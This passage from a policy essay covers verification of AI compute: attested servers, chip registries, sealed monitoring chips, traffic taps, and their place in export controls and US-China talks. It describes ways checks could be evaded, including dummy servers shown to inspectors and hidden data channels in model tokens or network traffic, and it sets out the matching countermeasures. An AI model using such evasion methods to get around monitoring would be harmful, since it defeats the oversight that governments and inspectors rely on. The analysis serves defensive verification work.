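Two courts have since disagreed about parallel versions of that designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

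The dispute suggests that a contract's value is a poor measure of a government's power over a supplier. The department could threaten Anthropic's sales to thousands of military contractors, some of them much larger customers than the department. Even under this pressure, Anthropic refused to accept a term it strongly opposed. A demand for attestation would probably meet less resistance, because it would require some engineering work but wouldn't conflict with a supplier's stated principles.

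Verification could have settled only part of the argument. If the department feared that Anthropic might secretly change a model after delivery, it could have used an attested server to confirm that the model was still the version it had accepted. The server could not have shown whether Anthropic had trained unwanted behaviour into that version. It also would not have addressed Anthropic's concern about how the department would use the model. To allow that check, the department would have had to show a supplier evidence of its classified work, and a military seems unlikely to agree to that.

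Suppliers will resist some terms in any negotiation, so officials who use their bargaining power to secure permitted uses or political neutrality have less left to demand technical proof about the models. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for many agencies, proposed a contract clause that would give civilian agencies, too, the right to use AI for any lawful purpose. So far the government has given higher priority to its freedom to use the models than to such proof.

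### Attested servers for sensitive work

The most plausible narrow requirement is to allow sensitive government data, or a model trained on them, only on servers that pass attestation. Suppose a contractor trains a model on the Navy's maintenance records and runs it on rented GPUs. The Navy keeps the model's decryption key on its own key broker. Each time a server starts, the broker checks signed reports from the processor and the GPU and releases the key only if both pass. If the contractor or the cloud company has loaded unapproved software, the model stays encrypted.

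Much of this is ready to use. The government would not be the only customer, because model owners already want the same protection. The claim is also narrow enough to check with a clear yes or no. LOGZONE's perfect score stood for more than two years before government assessors contradicted it, whereas a key broker would detect the wrong software the day it was loaded. GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* reports that Leslie Beavers, formerly the department's principal deputy chief information officer, has called for checking suppliers in "more of a continuous fashion".

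The price is reasonable for a small system. At the earlier figure of $788 per GPU per year, protecting 16 GPUs would cost about $12,600 a year. An outside CMMC assessment costs a similar amount, $10,000 to $17,000 a year when PreVeil's estimate is spread over three years. But attestation can't replace that assessment, because most of the 110 requirements concern matters such as staff training, visitors and the response to an attack.

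Sensitive unclassified work on commercial clouds is probably a better place to start than classified work. Classified data centres already have guards and cleared staff, so attestation adds less protection there. Many are also cut off from the internet and can't reach Nvidia's verification service, so the department would have to run its own verifier and carry in new reference values by hand. Few commercial customers would benefit from that effort.

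Public buyers can reduce such a rule to paperwork in several ways. A clause that only told suppliers to "use confidential computing" could end up like the department's 2007 rule on TPMs, especially if suppliers could confirm their own compliance. The Cyber AB concedes that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed, and it notes that IT staff who report a problem to their managers may seem to be admitting their own failure.

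Keeping the key with the agency removes much of that temptation, because nobody can run the model just by signing a form. But a routine firmware update could then lock the Navy out of its own maintenance system, so officials will want and need a way to override the check. If they have to record every override and report the number to an inspector general, outsiders can at least see whether the check still has any effect.

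## What early uses contribute to checking how AI is trained and used

A key broker can confirm for the Navy that a rented server runs the right software, but it cannot show another government how much computing went into a training run or whether a country is keeping an agreement to limit such runs. Avellar and Grunewald hope that the easier checks will lead to the harder ones. They argue that export controls let governments test verification methods on a narrow problem before needing them for international agreements.

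*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) outlines a longer path, which starts with demand for more secure chips from AI companies that want to protect their models and from the US government, which wants to enforce its export controls. Governments then require such chips for some uses. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, states use them to check on each other.

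About half of the first step has happened. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this, which it now does. The export-control half relied on the Biden administration's AI diffusion framework, which set security rules for some foreign data centres. The US has since rescinded most of that framework.

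### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues list four things an inspector of large-scale AI would have to confirm: declared work happened as described, it followed the rules, known data centres did no other work, and no hidden data centres exist. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

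| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chip signs a record of its work | Whoever owns or makes the chip may be able to forge the record |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
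| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A state may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first uses in AI mostly pay for the top row. The methods in the bottom three rows need no new product, and Baker and colleagues consider them the quickest to set up. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But the number of people who know about a project may fall as AI does more of the work.

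### Which parts carry over

The computing used in a training run is the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times the operations each performed per second. For 10,000 H100s that run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it is

10,000 × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The tools that export controls create demand for help mainly with the first number. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also collects power readings, which give some idea of how heavily the chips were used, but the chip doesn't sign these readings.

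Device keys could also let a chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues describe such certificates, and a limited open-source version already exists. A developer could use one to prove that a model came from a declared run, but nothing yet stops the developer from deleting the certificate of a run it wants to hide. Baker and colleagues outline a fix in which the chip starts only with software that logs everything, but this requires much more secure chips.

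Attestation services could help prove which model a company is serving. A customer's app would compare the hash of the model on the server with the hash of the model that passed a safety test. These services still lack an independent verifier, since Nvidia approves the chip's firmware and supplies the reference values. Baker and colleagues think a verifier chosen by both sides could approve the software instead of the chipmaker, but the chipmaker would have to cooperate.

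Protected areas make it possible to test a model while keeping it secret. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. An inspector could also rerun random pieces of a training run inside a protected area to check whether the results match. The protection does not yet cover a large training cluster, and it is not strong enough to withstand attacks by the machine's owner. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

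Landmark servers that time a chip's replies would also work fairly well for checking an agreement between states, because the speed of light is the same for everyone and each state could run its own server and trust its own clock. But the check depends on the key inside the chip. An agreement would also need to establish which building a chip is in, and a check accurate to 20 miles cannot distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

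A chip registry may be the most useful contribution that export controls could make to verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a location registry. They think new chips would be fairly easy to track because so few factories can make them. Chips already in use are harder to track. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular company and had located the data centres of only 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Each year without a registry adds to the stock of untracked chips, so starting early matters more for a registry than for the other components.

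But an export registry would leave out many of the chips that matter most to a treaty. The Chip Security Act would not apply inside the United States, and no American registry would cover the chips Huawei makes for Chinese customers. BIS's current records are also weak because they mostly show what companies shipped, not what each site holds today.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could test a chip registry without visiting owners by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If 1 per cent of the registered chips had gone missing, 300 requests would reveal at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Rival states could run the same check with a neutral collection point.

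Inspections are the closest to ready. Ansari rates them as deployable now, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But the US has no scheme for accrediting private inspectors of exported chips. Starting one would at least teach inspectors how people cheat, so they would know, for example, to ask staff to switch on servers that might be dummies. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers for an inspection, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

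That experience would be useful under any agreement. The accreditation would not, because China has no reason to accept inspectors whom BIS has approved.

### When the other side is a state

Export controls and commercial contracts mostly apply to companies that want something from the inspector. A Malaysian neocloud that needs a licence will keep its chips online and quickly fix a faulty report, because delay costs it money. It also trusts Nvidia enough to buy Nvidia's chips. A rival state, however, may gain more from cheating than from approval, and it has the time and spare chips to practise getting around the checks.

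The two sides would also distrust each other for different reasons. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and both use signed reports from Nvidia chips as proof. American officials would worry that China had extracted keys from its chips. Chinese officials would worry that the chips leaked secrets, and that Washington could make Nvidia sign false reports for American data centres. Better protection against tampering would address only the American worry.

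Replacing the chips with ones that both sides trust would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and several times as many AI chips are now in use. It is also unclear how to prove that a complex chip has no back door. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a very capable adversary.

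The evidence may not have to be perfect, because a state also has to consider what it would gain by cheating. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, states keep an agreement if cheats are caught early enough to have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning an AI race, uncontrolled development has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a state that cheats at those limits can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01 times the value of the agreement, which is about break-even. These inputs are guesses, but they show why the speed of detection matters.

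### Sealed chips and separate monitors

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small second processor. All data to and from the AI chip would pass through the second processor, which could count the chip's operations and sign the total. The processors in a cluster could combine their totals, so a state could prove that a model took fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe the signing key and could permanently disable the AI chip.

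Both states could read the published design and take random samples apart to check that the factory had followed it. They could also let the guarantee processor block forbidden work, under rules that several states would have to approve. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security and possibly to use a modified network card to monitor a whole server.

Baker and colleagues see advantages in attaching separate monitors to AI chips instead of modifying the chips themselves. A monitor's designers can keep it simple and concentrate on security, while an AI chip's designers have to put speed first. Operators could also add monitors to chips they already own. However, an inspector has to infer what the chip did from outside, and a thorough system might need millions of monitors.

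The traffic monitor in the *Fingerprinting* paper has no processor that both sides have to trust. The inspector's device sends its hashes of the data centre's traffic out through an optical fibre. A passive splitter divides the light and gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

The operator might try to hide messages in spare parts of the network traffic, so the monitor overwrites those parts with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two to generate the random numbers, so neither side can control the result.

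Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

A serious gap remains in the AI model's own answers. Small differences in arithmetic mean that an inspector who reruns a request may not get exactly the same words. An operator could use this freedom to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. With 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry

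200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical answers every time would close most of this gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published some, so part of the solution may come from commercial developers.

By June 2026 the researchers had simulated their monitor in software but had not built the device. The simulation ran at 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Financial exchanges and military networks already use similar taps and hashing hardware, so the most useful early buyers for this approach may be outside AI.

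### Time and money

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan combines simple monitoring hardware with one data centre that both sides have checked, where they could run tests on secret models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a public research programme to build a flexHEG prototype.

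| Missing part | Estimated time or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the traffic monitor | A small team for a few months, plus cheaper parts | *Fingerprinting* paper |
| One flexHEG version for existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Mature flexHEG prototype | Three years and about $30 million | IFP |
| Working checks on data-centre computing | Up to five years | Harack and colleagues |
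| Operation counters in enough chips | Five and a half to eight years | Estimate cited by Ansari |

Most of these estimates come from people who want the work to go ahead, so they may be optimistic. They also measure time from when funding starts. But even several times $30 million would be a small sum in this industry, where Nvidia alone takes in $216 billion a year.

The obstacle is that exporters, hospitals and other early buyers don't need these parts. IFP doubts that companies will build the technology on their own, and thinks they certainly won't do so in time for the data centres now under construction. This is a good argument for publicly funding the research, whatever happens with export controls.

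### Would export controls help or spoil an agreement?

The practical case for starting with export controls is strong. Smugglers would make real attempts to defeat the tools, and engineers could fix the weaknesses this exposed before a treaty depended on the tools. Export enforcement also has a budget, and the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, fifteen times the cost of IFP's whole programme.

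The danger is that China would see the tools as American weapons, because they would already have been used to keep chips out of China. China's regulator has already treated location tracking as a security threat. Enforcement officials may also want to hide some of their methods from smugglers, but Petrie and colleagues insist that a design for rival states must be fully open. A compulsory tracker in American chips would also give foreign buyers another reason to choose Huawei, which has its own plans for confidential computing.

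This objection applies more to institutions than to methods. Chinese engineers can check the timing formula themselves, and a random sample works just as well if they help to draw it. But a key that Nvidia certifies or a registry that BIS controls will always belong to one side. Export controls are therefore more likely to produce useful experience than to produce a system that both countries can adopt as it is.

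The US-China talks of 2026 are the closest thing to a test, but a weak one. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule on remote access to chips took effect. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that they nevertheless agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI. Tighter export controls evidently did not end the talks. But the talks have not produced a verification plan, so China has not yet had to decide whether it would accept a tool with American origins.

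The agreements Trump and Xi have reached so far would make little use of such tools. An incident channel mostly needs officials to answer calls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because militaries won't let rivals examine the weapons closely.

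Keys, registries and inspectors would be much better suited to checking a limit on training in large data centres. But inspectors can't check such a limit until the US and Chinese governments decide what it covers. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House told reporters that the two leaders agreed in September to call the technology "super intelligence". They discussed it again in Shenzhen without settling on a definition.
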